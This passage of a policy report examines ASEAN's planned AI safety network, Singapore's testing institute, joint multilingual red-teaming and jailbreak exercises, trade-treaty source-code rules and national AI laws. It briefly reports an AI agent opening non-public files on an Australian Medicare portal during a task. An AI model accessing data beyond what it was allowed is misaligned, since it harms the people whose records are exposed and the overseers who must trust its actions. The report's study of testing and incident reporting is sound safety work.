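It remains unconfirmed whether ASEAN has kept to Kao's timetable. The network has no publicly known launch date, director, staff number or budget. The leaders' summit in Manila in November would have been a natural occasion to announce a launch. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*, a digest compiled partly by AI, lists "AI safety" among the summit's new agreements, but the agreement it describes is a partnership with Japan, and it does not mention a launch of the network.

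Leaders have declared ASEAN AI SAFE, but it may not yet have staff in Kuala Lumpur. Another speech calling the network a milestone would be little evidence of progress. Stronger evidence would be a signed agreement with Malaysia on the secretariat's legal status, a named director, a published budget or a work plan approved by senior digital officials. If the digital ministers' next annual meeting passes without any of these, the project has probably stalled.

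The network could also fail in less obvious ways. The secretariat could open with a staff of three Malaysian officials who have other duties. It could spend its first two years on launch events and workshops, which are easy to count but hard to evaluate. Or it could become a regional office for whichever partner funds it.

### How it compares with a national safety institute

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed team that studies and tests AI systems. Singapore has the only well-established one in ASEAN. The government designated it in 2024, building on a research centre it had launched at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million.

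The institute develops ways to test frontier and generative models for data leaks, cybersecurity threats, fraud and harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. It also checks whether the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests still work in languages other than English. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited the institute as an example for other countries, including those that only buy or borrow AI.

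| | ASEAN AI SAFE | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A non-binding declaration by leaders | Designation by one government |
| Who sets priorities | Digital ministers and officials, by consensus | The Singapore government |
| Tests models | Not among its stated functions | Yes |
| Can force a developer to hand over a model | No | No |
| Staff | None publicly known | Researchers already at work |
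| Money | Model left to ministers | Public research funding |

Singapore's institute and the network have similar legal powers. The institute is a research body and cannot order a company to open a model for inspection, so it depends on published models, paid access and the goodwill of developers. Unlike the network, it has staff who can run a test at short notice without asking eleven governments.

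Singapore has advantages that are hard to copy, including wealth, strong universities, and the regional offices of AI companies. Laos would gain little from founding its own institute with two employees, but it might gain a good deal from a network that let it ask Singapore's institute to test a model in Lao. The declaration permits that arrangement, but Singapore has to agree to it and somebody has to pay for it.

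### The tests the region can build on

Singapore has already led two kinds of test relevant to its neighbours. In late 2024 its regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming exercise with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The participants came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Fifty-four specialists in subjects such as language and culture attended an in-person workshop, and more than 300 people took part online.

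Participants tested four language models: Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean programme built for Southeast Asian languages. They wrote everyday requests in English and in regional languages, looking for answers that relied on stereotypes about sex, ethnicity, religion, nationality or class. IMDA reported in 2025 that about seven in ten successful attempts were in regional languages. Stereotypes about men and women were the most common.

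That result suggests that guardrails are weaker outside English, but it doesn't measure how much weaker. If participants had also made 70% of all their attempts in regional languages, the models would have failed at the same rate in English and regional languages. The exercise is better evidence that people who know a culture find failures an English-language test would miss.

The other tests come from the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has run three joint exercises, and Singapore is its only ASEAN member.

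- **November 2024.** Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a pilot on Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a document.
- **February 2025.** Singapore led a test of two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The testers translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around guardrails.
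- **Mid-2025.** The institutes turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software and websites. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity.

In the ten-language exercise, both a language model and human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable. Guardrails varied in strength between languages and between types of harm. The model was a less reliable judge in some cases, so human reviewers had to check its judgments. This raises the cost of testing for a small state, which cannot just publish the scores from an automatic judge. The third exercise mainly examined how to test agents, and the institutes did not present it as a ranking of models.

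The models tested in these exercises are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what people in Jakarta or Hanoi use today, but the methods are less dated. Of the ten languages, only English, Malay and Mandarin are official languages in an ASEAN state. The red-teaming exercise added Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese but left out Burmese, Filipino, Khmer, Lao and Tetum, one of Timor-Leste's two official languages. Most of these have millions of speakers, and commercial developers have little reason to test their models carefully in them.

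Filling this gap would be a sensible first project for ASEAN AI SAFE. The joint exercise used slightly over 600 prompts per language, so adding five languages would require a little over 3,000 translations, plus native speakers to review the answers. A team of translators and a few engineers could do this in months. They would not need a data centre or any developer's permission, since anyone can download open-weight models (those with published trained parameters) and rent access to most others.

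### Learning about an incident after 84 days

Safety requires testing before an incident, but a government also needs to hear when something has gone wrong on its own systems. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

Australia was an unlikely country to face such a delay, since it is a wealthy ally of the United States, took part in the joint tests, and had announced its own AI safety institute in November 2025. An ASEAN member with fewer contacts in California could easily have waited longer. The question is what a regional network would need to shorten the wait.

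The developer took part of the 84 days to realise what its agent had done, and the rest to call the government. Contact lists and deadlines can shorten the second delay but not the first.

**Contact points.** A developer that wants to warn the Lao government has to know whom to call. Each member could name one office, with a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at night. A national cyber response team is the natural choice where one exists. ASEAN also has a regional team for cyber incidents, the ASEAN Regional CERT. In the Hanoi declaration, the digital ministers asked for it to enable "timely cross-border information sharing" and joint responses. The AI network could use this channel instead of building another.

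Cyber teams usually look for an attacker, but there may be none when an AI agent accesses private files it shouldn't while doing an ordinary task. Unless the members agree that this counts as an incident, a duty officer who receives a report of it could reasonably file it and do nothing. ASEAN's guide on generative AI already suggests a shared definition of an AI incident, which would be a good place to start.

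**A deadline.** The members would have to choose both a length and a starting point. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, counted from when they become aware of it. A similar rule for AI agents might work like this if one opened patient files on a health ministry's website in Laos:

| Days after discovery | Who acts | Action |
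|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Establishes that its agent probably opened private files |
| 3 | Developer | Sends the Lao contact point a short notice with the date, the system and what the agent opened |
| 4 | Lao contact point | Alerts the health ministry, which saves its records and closes the gap |
| 7 | Network secretariat | With Lao consent, warns the other ten members |
| 30 | Developer | Sends a full report |

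If the developer took 20 days to notice, Laos would know on day 23, about two months sooner than Australia did. If the developer took 80 days, Laos would know on day 83, only one day sooner. The rule would therefore work much better with a promise that developers will monitor their agents and, after one such incident, search their records for others.

Developers should be able to send an incomplete early notice. If they have to explain everything within three days, they will either delay officially "discovering" the problem or send a notice from which their lawyers have removed the useful details.

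**Agreements with developers.** ASEAN AI SAFE cannot impose any of this on a company. A member state can write the duty into national law, but would struggle to enforce it against a firm without a local office. It can also put the duty into its ministries' contracts for AI services, but these would not bind a company that sells the ministries nothing, even if that company's agent opens their files. A voluntary agreement with the main developers would cover more cases, though with weaker penalties.

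A regional body can help here because one agreement covering eleven states is more attractive to a developer than eleven separate ones, and the whole region would know if a developer refused. In return, companies would probably want confidentiality, because a description of how an agent got into one portal could help someone get into another. They may doubt that eleven governments can keep those details secret. It would help to give the details only to the affected state and send the others a general warning.

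Some members will also hesitate to tell their neighbours that a ministry left files exposed, and ASEAN would not reach consensus on a rule that ignored this reluctance. In the example, the Lao government therefore consents before the regional warning goes out, even though this may delay the warning.

Gill made a broader case for reporting at the same Singapore conference, saying that it "cannot be done through ad hoc arrangements", as The Straits Times reported. Australia may be a useful partner for ASEAN on reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a digital cooperation package at the Manila summit, and his government plans to promote its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). ASEAN negotiators could ask Australia to include a shared notification procedure, since its recent reason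 to want one is at least as strong as any other government's.

### The partnership with Japan

On 17 November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ASEAN's leaders in Manila that the two sides had launched a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. It is meant to deal with risks from the rapid development of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*.

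Few details are public so far. 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), a Russian summary of a Kyodo report, says Japan and ASEAN welcomed the launch and expect to exchange information and best practices. Takaichi said that AI has created new weaknesses and that Japan will look for solutions to the most pressing problems with ASEAN, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026). None of these reports mentions a budget, staff or a plan to test models.

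The name also leaves the subject unclear, because in English it covers both safety and security. The Japanese report uses a word that normally means national security, but that is the newspaper's own translation from English. Takaichi's talk of new weaknesses would fit a programme on AI-assisted cyberattacks better than one on unfair lending, for example. The partnership is separate from the Japan-ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative, which is about building and using AI.

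Even so, Japan could supply much of what the Kuala Lumpur secretariat lacks. It has had its own AI safety institute since 2024 and took part in the joint tests in Japanese. Its testers could train colleagues from Cambodia or the Philippines. Japan also already funds ASEAN bodies without demanding to run them. Singapore is well placed to connect the two projects because it has been coordinating ASEAN's relations with Japan and will chair ASEAN in 2027.

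The partnership could bypass the network if Japan deals with each digital ministry separately. The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would then lose an obvious source of money and work. ASEAN's officials should ask early whether the network will be Japan's counterpart, and whether "exchange of information" includes incident reports and test results or only presentations at a yearly meeting.

### What the network can do without access to models

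Chua and colleagues offer the fullest set of proposals for the region. Their report is a joint project of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that trains officials and promotes AI safety in the region. It draws on six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025 and makes ten recommendations, some for ASEAN and some for national governments.

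Recommendations for ASEAN include making national approaches compatible instead of imposing identical rules, cooperating more on capacity-building, research and catastrophic risks, and handling great-power rivalry pragmatically. National governments are advised to carry out their existing policies, collect better data, simplify their institutions, prepare for risks from frontier AI and work with foreign partners. The recommendations also favour open-source safety tools adapted to local cultures and multilingual language models.

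The advice about compatible rules fits how ASEAN works, and the network could start on it with a few lawyers and policy officials. Work on catastrophic risk is harder. Testers checking whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon would ideally have access to it before release, with its guardrails switched off, and would include biologists, who may need security clearance. ASEAN AI SAFE has no agreement with any developer for such access, and no known technical staff who could use it. A sceptic could fairly say that, without these, the network will produce reports about risks it cannot measure itself.

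This objection is correct about testing for severe harms before release. No amount of regional coordination would give testers in Kuala Lumpur access to a laboratory in San Francisco. Hiring would be slow even with money, since AI companies pay people who can do this work far more. Chua and colleagues list limited capacity and poor cybersecurity among the region's shared problems, so they do not assume that the region already has the skills.

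But it is too pessimistic about the rest of the work. Language tests depend more on native speakers than on special access. Incident reporting needs contact details and agreements, and a state can prepare for a catastrophe without measuring its probability. For example, the network could simulate an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down hospital systems in three countries, and find out which ministries fail to respond. It could also ask Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom to share the results of tests their institutes have already run, and employ two or three people to explain those results to ministers. Even this modest network would provide support that a state such as Cambodia currently lacks.

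ASEAN AI SAFE would remain weak on severe harms. If a foreign institute found that a popular model was dangerous, the network could pass on the warning but could not verify it or order the model off the market. Each member would have to decide for itself whether to restrict the model. A secretariat that claimed to certify frontier models as safe under these conditions would be worse than no secretariat, because governments might rely on its certification.

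How much of this happens may depend on Singapore's year as chair. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) lists the country's announced AI priorities as wider adoption among businesses, shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. Safety is compatible with all of these, but Singapore would get little credit for finishing a network that began as Malaysia's project.

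Other forums are already taking up the same tasks. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026) reports that Vietnam proposed cooperation on AI testing and safety assessment that would take account of local languages and cultures. It did so at a September 2026 meeting of Chinese and ASEAN officials in Nanning, where all eleven ASEAN members were represented. The proposal would have suited ASEAN AI SAFE well. The longer the network's secretariat takes to open, the more such work will go to forums that ASEAN shares with larger powers.

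## Making binding rules in Southeast Asia

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. The agreement is legally binding and covers AI, but trade officials negotiated it to make digital business easier, and it probably requires little on AI beyond cooperation. A member that wants enforceable AI safety rules still has to write its own, and so far only Vietnam has passed a general AI law.

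### How ASEAN negotiated DEFA

Talks on ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) began in September 2023. The *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) assigned the negotiations to ASEAN's committee on electronic commerce and the digital economy, which reported to senior economic officials and ministers. The committee had to coordinate with other ASEAN bodies, but the digital ministries' AI specialists did not lead the talks.

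Indonesia's coordinating economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, announced "substantial agreement" in October 2025 after the 14th round of talks in Jakarta, MLex (2025) reported. But in March 2026 a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles. On 7 May 2026 ministers in Cebu directed the senior economic officials to settle the remaining issues. The officials finished in Manila three weeks later, according to the chair's statement from ASEAN (2026).

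Companies and civil society groups both tried to influence the text. The EU-ASEAN Business Council's *DEFA Draft Text Suggestions* (2025) is 94 pages long and proposes, among other things, stopping members from using data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country) as a cybersecurity tool. In the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*, Liza Garcia, who heads a Philippine digital rights group, complained that "the text is not made public and participation is not open". Secrecy is normal in trade talks because governments don't want to reveal their concessions early, but it also gave outside AI experts little chance to find a badly drafted clause while officials could still change it.

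The finished agreement covers digital trade, data flows and privacy, electronic payments, digital identity, cybersecurity, competition, AI and the movement of skilled workers. It also protects source code, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*.

### When DEFA takes effect

According to Singapore's trade ministry, cited in The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), DEFA will enter into force 180 days after signing and replace ASEAN's 2019 e-commerce agreement. Counted from 14 November, the 180 days end on 13 May 2027.

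It is less clear how this date fits with ratification. The Philippine official who spoke to BusinessWorld in March said that each member would put the text through its domestic approval process, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The 180 days could be a deadline for members to finish those procedures, or the treaty could start on the fixed date and apply only to members that have finished. The treaty's final clauses should settle this, and an adviser would need to read them before telling a minister that DEFA binds anyone in May.

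Earlier agreements give reason to doubt the date. The e-commerce agreement dates from January 2019 but entered into force only in December 2021. The Philippines signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade pact, in November 2020, and its Senate approved it more than two years later. DEFA could move faster because it is a priority for Singapore, the next chair, but a chair cannot speed up approval by the Philippine Senate.

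Members will also carry out DEFA at different speeds. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries ready for an initiative can start and others can join later. This resembles the ASEAN Minus X formula, which applies only to economic commitments. A few members that want to cooperate on testing AI systems may therefore find DEFA useful, because they could present the tests as part of an economic treaty that all eleven members have already accepted.

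### What DEFA requires on AI

The wording of the AI article matters more than its presence in the treaty. techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement* noted in June 2026 that the full text was not yet public, and the official statements and press reports on the signing list AI as a subject without quoting the article. Comments from officials and analysts suggest that the article creates a duty to cooperate.

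The 2023 negotiating framework put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up mechanisms for regulators to cooperate on standards and rules. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), wrote before the text was final that the AI provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of best practices but "lack binding obligations". *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a tracker run by the digital rights group EngageMedia, similarly describes an AI chapter that encourages members to follow ASEAN's voluntary guide. The tracker still lists the treaty as under negotiation, so its description may not match the signed text.

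A clause in a binding treaty can still require almost nothing. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, commits its parties only to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted and safe AI. A government could meet that duty by holding a seminar. If the clause instead said "shall notify the other parties within three days", the parties could check whether a government had complied. The first thing to look for in DEFA's AI article is therefore verbs like "notify", which commit governments to specific actions.

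Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, told reporters in September that AI agreements among ASEAN members typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, which usually means retraining and upskilling workers. Members had yet to settle the specific programmes and would have to negotiate them "once the Defa becomes effective", he said (SunStar, 2026).

If the treaty starts on time, those negotiations will begin in mid-2027 under Singapore's chairmanship. A government that wants more than training courses should have a proposal ready by then, with a cost estimate and a willing partner. The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to US$5 billion by 2030 to help implement DEFA, as The Business Times' *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* reported. The bank's president said there was a shortage of projects to invest in, not of capital. He was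 talking mainly about infrastructure, but a government could easily ask whether testing AI systems in Khmer or Lao would qualify.

### The source-code clause

DEFA's source-code clause could affect AI safety more than its AI article, because the clause may limit what a regulator can demand from a company. Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer. Companies usually keep it secret, and they worry that a government will demand it as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to a local competitor.

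Mahirah Mahusin and Hilmy Prilliadi of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), a think tank in Jakarta, compared source code clauses in similar treaties to advise the DEFA negotiators. Their 2025 paper, *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, shows the options the negotiators had, but not which one they chose.

The usual clause bars a government from requiring companies to transfer or give access to source code as a condition for selling software in its market. It generally covers mass-market software, but not software for critical infrastructure or software custom-made for a government. Companies can still share their code by contract or under an open-source licence.

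The exceptions for regulators differ from treaty to treaty:

- The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries, lets a government require changes to code so that it complies with the law, but does not explicitly guarantee that officials can see the code.
- Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea let authorities see code for investigations, enforcement and court cases, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The British and Korean agreements also extend the prohibition to algorithms "expressed in that source code".
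- The EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement explicitly allows access both before and after a product reaches the market, including for conformity assessments, which check a product against technical or safety standards.

Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA allow access at both stages. Civil society groups had asked for something similar during the talks. The Consumers' Association of Penang's *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* listed the power to "access and audit source code and algorithms" among those that governments should keep. JETRO reported that the source-code rule, as it stood in 2025, had national-security exceptions, but these would be poorly suited to justifying checks on a medical chatbot. When ministers signed the treaty, Gan also spoke of exceptions for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, but those applied to the rules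 on data flows.

### An audit request as a test

Suppose a Singaporean company wants to sell Thai hospitals a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a doctor. It sells the same product across the region. Thailand's health ministry worries that the chatbot will miss emergencies when patients describe them in Thai slang, so it requires a safety audit before approving it. The table shows how the ministry's requests would probably fare if DEFA followed each of the three models.

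| The ministry asks for | CPTPP model | Singapore–Australia model | EU–Singapore model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to put 2,000 test questions to the chatbot | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The company's own test results and complaint records | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The code that decides when to send a patient to a doctor, before approval | Probably forbidden | Doubtful, since no investigation is under way | Allowed |
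| The same code, after a patient has died | Not guaranteed | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards |
| The model's weights | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The first two requests do not involve source code. The testers type questions and read the answers, and the company hands over documents. Much AI safety testing works this way, so most of the audit would fall outside the prohibition and need no exception. The ministry could also refuse to approve a chatbot that failed, because the clause limits demands for code and doesn't give anyone a right to sell an unsafe product.

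The third request is the most likely to cause a dispute. If the tests show that the chatbot ignores chest pain in one question out of fifty, the inspectors may want to see whether the fault lies in a written rule or the underlying model. Under the CPTPP model, the company could refuse to show the code and offer to make the fix itself. The ministry would then have to repeat the tests and hope that the 2,000 questions included the kind of case the company had missed.

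Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Mahusin and Prilliadi define source code as human-readable instructions written by programmers, so the clause would not protect weights, which nobody writes or can read in that way. A company might argue that weights are part of a protected algorithm, if DEFA covers algorithms, and it is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed. The ministry rarely needs a copy of the weights, because even tests with the guardrails switched off can run on the company's own computers. The clause probably doesn't forbid a government from asking for such tests, but it doesn't oblige any developer to agree.

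The ministry could improve its position by asking to read the code in a locked room at the company's office instead of asking for a copy. This would pose much less risk to trade secrets. The ministry should also ask the same of Thai companies, and ask for code only when its tests leave a specific question open. If the company still objected, the ministry could probably turn to the treaty's general exceptions. ASEAN trade agreements normally have one for measures necessary to protect health, but the government has to show that the measure is necessary.

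Some members already have laws that give officials access. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for public bodies to hand over the code or leave it with a third party. In Malaysia, police with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data, including source code where necessary. Thailand's trade secrets law lets agencies disclose secrets to protect public health, a broader power than the ministry would need for its audit.

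Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* points out that DEFA will exist alongside the CPTPP, which includes Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. Even if DEFA's exceptions turn out to be generous, a Malaysian inspector asking a Canadian or Japanese company for code would still be subject to the CPTPP's older, stricter clause. DEFA may not protect a Californian developer, since such clauses normally cover only companies from member countries. A subsidiary in Singapore might qualify, however.

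### The declaration on small businesses

On 15 November, a day after the signing, the leaders issued the ASEAN Leaders' Declaration on AI-Powered MSME Growth. The declaration, which unlike DEFA is not legally binding, aims to get more micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) to use AI.

The declaration suits a low-risk aim like helping a bakery in Davao adopt AI bookkeeping, because a government that does nothing mostly harms its own businesses. But if the software records a nonexistent tax deduction and the bakery pays a fine, the declaration gives the bakery's owner no claim against the supplier. She would have to rely on her contract and on Philippine consumer law.

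### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations that develop, supply or use AI in Vietnam, but exempts systems used only for defence, security or cryptography. It has three risk classes.

| Class | What puts a system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
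| High | It could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, or public or national interests | Conformity assessment before use, risk management, records and human oversight |
| Medium | It could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI | Notification and transparency |
| Low | Everything else | Few |

Suppliers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry if they rate the risk as medium or high. This saves the ministry from examining thousands of harmless products, but a supplier can avoid most of the duties by calling its chatbot low-risk. Whether the law works will therefore depend on how often officials check these classifications and whether they have the staff to do so.

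The law also requires organisations to report serious incidents, which no ASEAN text does. It leaves the size of fines to government decrees. Systems in use before March 2026 must comply by March 2027, or by September 2027 in health care, education and finance. It is too early to tell whether the law has made anyone safer.

### Drafts in four other countries

Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines have each taken a different approach, and none had a comparable law in force when Vietnam's took effect. Their drafts have changed often, so an adviser will need the latest version from the relevant ministry or parliament.

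Thailand's electronic transactions agency consulted the public in 2025 on principles for a law that would let regulators in each sector decide which uses of AI to ban or treat as high-risk. This puts the decision with people who know hospitals or banks, but two regulators could treat the same model differently. Malaysia's digital minister planned to have an AI governance bill ready by about mid-2026. Indonesia's digital ministry drafted two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and the other on ethics. The president can issue these without a parliamentary vote, which makes them quicker to adopt and easier for a successor to replace.

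Philippine legislators have filed many competing AI bills. One, which Senator Pia Cayetano filed in 2025, would set up a national AI commission with regulatory powers. Competition between bills can improve the resulting law, but it can also take up a whole congressional term, after which the sponsors have to file again.

Singapore has no general AI law and relies on guidance, testing tools and rules for particular sectors. It wrote most of ASEAN's AI texts and has little reason to push for a regional law stricter than its own rules.

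### Legislating first or waiting for the region

The other members have to decide whether to follow Vietnam or wait for a common approach. Cambodia, for example, could pass a law in 2027 and start receiving incident reports that year. When regional talks began, it would also have a text to defend and officials who had tried to apply it.

The risk of going first is greater for Cambodia than for Vietnam. Vietnam has about 100 million people, and a developer that dislikes its rules will probably still want to sell there. Cambodia has about 17 million, so a developer might not offer its product there. Cambodia would also need people to run the system. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* counted only six members with an explicit AI strategy when it was written, and a state without a strategy is unlikely to have a team ready to review conformity assessments.

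Waiting avoids these drawbacks but could take years. If DEFA starts in May 2027 and members then take as long over an AI text as they took over DEFA, they will sign the AI text in mid-2030. They would then have to ratify it, and it might not contain any safety duties.

A short law would suit Cambodia better than copying Vietnam or waiting. It could require developers and government suppliers to report serious incidents, give one ministry the power to test systems before public bodies buy them, and leave the list of high-risk uses to a decree that ministers can change in a week. These provisions are unlikely to conflict with a later regional agreement. The reporting duty would also cost developers little, so it would give them little reason to leave. If a year passes without a decree, a named office or a report, the law has failed in practice, and a longer one won't help.

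### Whether ASEAN needs a binding agreement on AI safety

Public arguments for binding AI rules in ASEAN have mostly concerned DEFA, not a separate safety treaty. ERIA argued for "embedding AI-related commitments into the DEFA" to align members' rules with global standards and reduce risks. EngageMedia objects that non-binding guidelines let technology companies avoid enforceable assessments of their effect on human rights. As DEFA approached signing, China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) reported analysts' view that its success would be best measured by whether members could respond to the risks of technologies like AI.

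These arguments are stronger for harms that cross borders. A badly designed lending tool mostly hurts borrowers in the country that allowed it, and that country can fix the problem. But if an AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Vientiane, the same agent may be inside one in Hanoi, and Vietnam needs Laos to report the break-in. A voluntary promise is weakest here, because sharing the information would embarrass the government that has it. ASEAN has made binding security rules before, in its treaty for a zone free of nuclear weapons.

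Opponents of binding rules can point to ASEAN's record with treaties. Members signed an agreement on haze from forest fires in 2002, after smoke from Indonesia had repeatedly covered Singapore and Malaysia, but Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014. The problem would be worse for frontier AI, because the main developers are in countries that could not join an ASEAN treaty.

Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for binding rules to keep up. When the DEFA talks began in 2023, public debate about AI was mostly about chatbots, and a detailed safety treaty drafted then would probably have included little about AI agents.

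The US-ASEAN Business Council and the lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, who defended the voluntary guides, would presumably oppose a binding instrument too. Chua and colleagues, who prefer compatible national rules to identical ones, have less obvious commercial reasons for caution.

The objections are convincing against a general AI treaty with common risk classes and a regional regulator. Members would spend years negotiating definitions, and the need for consensus would remove most of the duties. The same objections are much weaker against a protocol of two or three pages that required members to have contact points, warn neighbours within set deadlines and help with investigations. It would bind governments instead of developers, so it would not matter that the developers are in California. It would also not depend on particular technology, and members could ratify it without agreeing on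 what counts as a high-risk system.

Members reluctant to expose a ministry's failures might accept a duty to warn if they could withhold the ministry's name and the technical details. The protocol would also need a response to members that ignored it. A yearly public list of late warnings is probably the most that eleven governments would agree to.

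## Negotiating AI texts in the UN General Assembly and the Global Dialogue

An ASEAN protocol on AI incidents would leave out the United States and China. Both are members of the UN General Assembly, which in August 2025 created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The Assembly's texts on AI are not legally binding, so a smaller state that gets the wording it wants into one still has to persuade others to act on it. But diplomats routinely copy wording from one UN text into the next, and wording that every government has already accepted is hard to oppose later.

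### What states agreed in 2024

The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text. The resolution calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also encourages them to promote risk checks before systems are used, and ways for users and outsiders to report faults. In July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text on capacity-building.

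Secretary-General António Guterres set up his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, argued for a UN role partly on the grounds that some 118 countries had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) repeats this figure.

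The report made seven proposals. On 22 September, days after it came out, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment by governments, not a treaty, and its treatment of the seven proposals varies widely from one to the next.

| The advisory body proposed | The Compact's answer |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel on AI | Accepted |
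| A policy dialogue twice a year | Accepted, with the frequency left open |
| An exchange for AI standards | No exchange, only a call for standards bodies to cooperate |
| A network for developing skills and capacity | General promises of partnerships |
| A global fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary financing |
| A global framework for AI data | A working group on data governance in general |
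| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A general digital office |

States dropped the plan to make the standards exchange a UN body and reduced the fund to a request for ideas. Both decisions hurt states with little money or expertise the most. The advisory body had also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and verify, but did not recommend one at that stage, so none of the 2024 texts contains a plan for inspecting AI models.

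In the Compact, member states left the design of the panel and the dialogue to a later negotiation. They asked the Assembly's President to appoint two co-facilitators for that negotiation, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

### How a draft becomes a resolution

A resolution can start with a sponsor, as 78/265 did, or with an instruction in an earlier text. A sponsor controls the draft and can withdraw it. Co-facilitators work for the whole membership and have to look neutral, so smaller states usually find them easier to approach. The later steps are much the same in both cases.

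1. **First draft.** The sponsor or co-facilitators collect views and write a "zero draft". Sometimes they issue an elements paper before it, which lists ideas without proposing wording. It is cheapest to get a sentence in at this stage, because nobody has to give anything up for it.
2. **Informal consultations.** Diplomats go through the text in a conference room and propose changes. Many smaller states speak through the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that includes all eleven ASEAN members. These meetings produce no official record, so the published drafts show what changed but rarely who asked for it.
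3. **Silence procedure.** The co-facilitators send out what they hope is the final text with a deadline. If no state objects by then, they treat it as agreed. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks, and even the smallest mission can send one by email.
4. **Tabling.** The sponsor or the Assembly's President formally submits the draft. If it needs new money, the budget committee has to consider the cost, which is why so many drafts contain the words "within existing resources".
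5. **Adoption.** The Assembly adopts the text without a vote unless a state asks for one. States can then explain their position, which lets them join a consensus while rejecting a particular paragraph.

A state that waits until the last step to object usually fails. When the Pact for the Future and the Compact came up for adoption, Russia proposed an amendment. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the whole package without a vote.

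### Resolution 79/325 from first draft to adoption

The co-facilitators for the new bodies were Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde, and Spain's, Héctor José Gómez Hernández. They consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other interested groups on 18 February, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). A zero draft followed on 19 March.

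The negotiators mainly had to settle who would choose the experts on the Scientific Panel and what the Dialogue would lead to, and their answers to both questions kept changing.

| Draft | Who chooses the Panel | What comes out of the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
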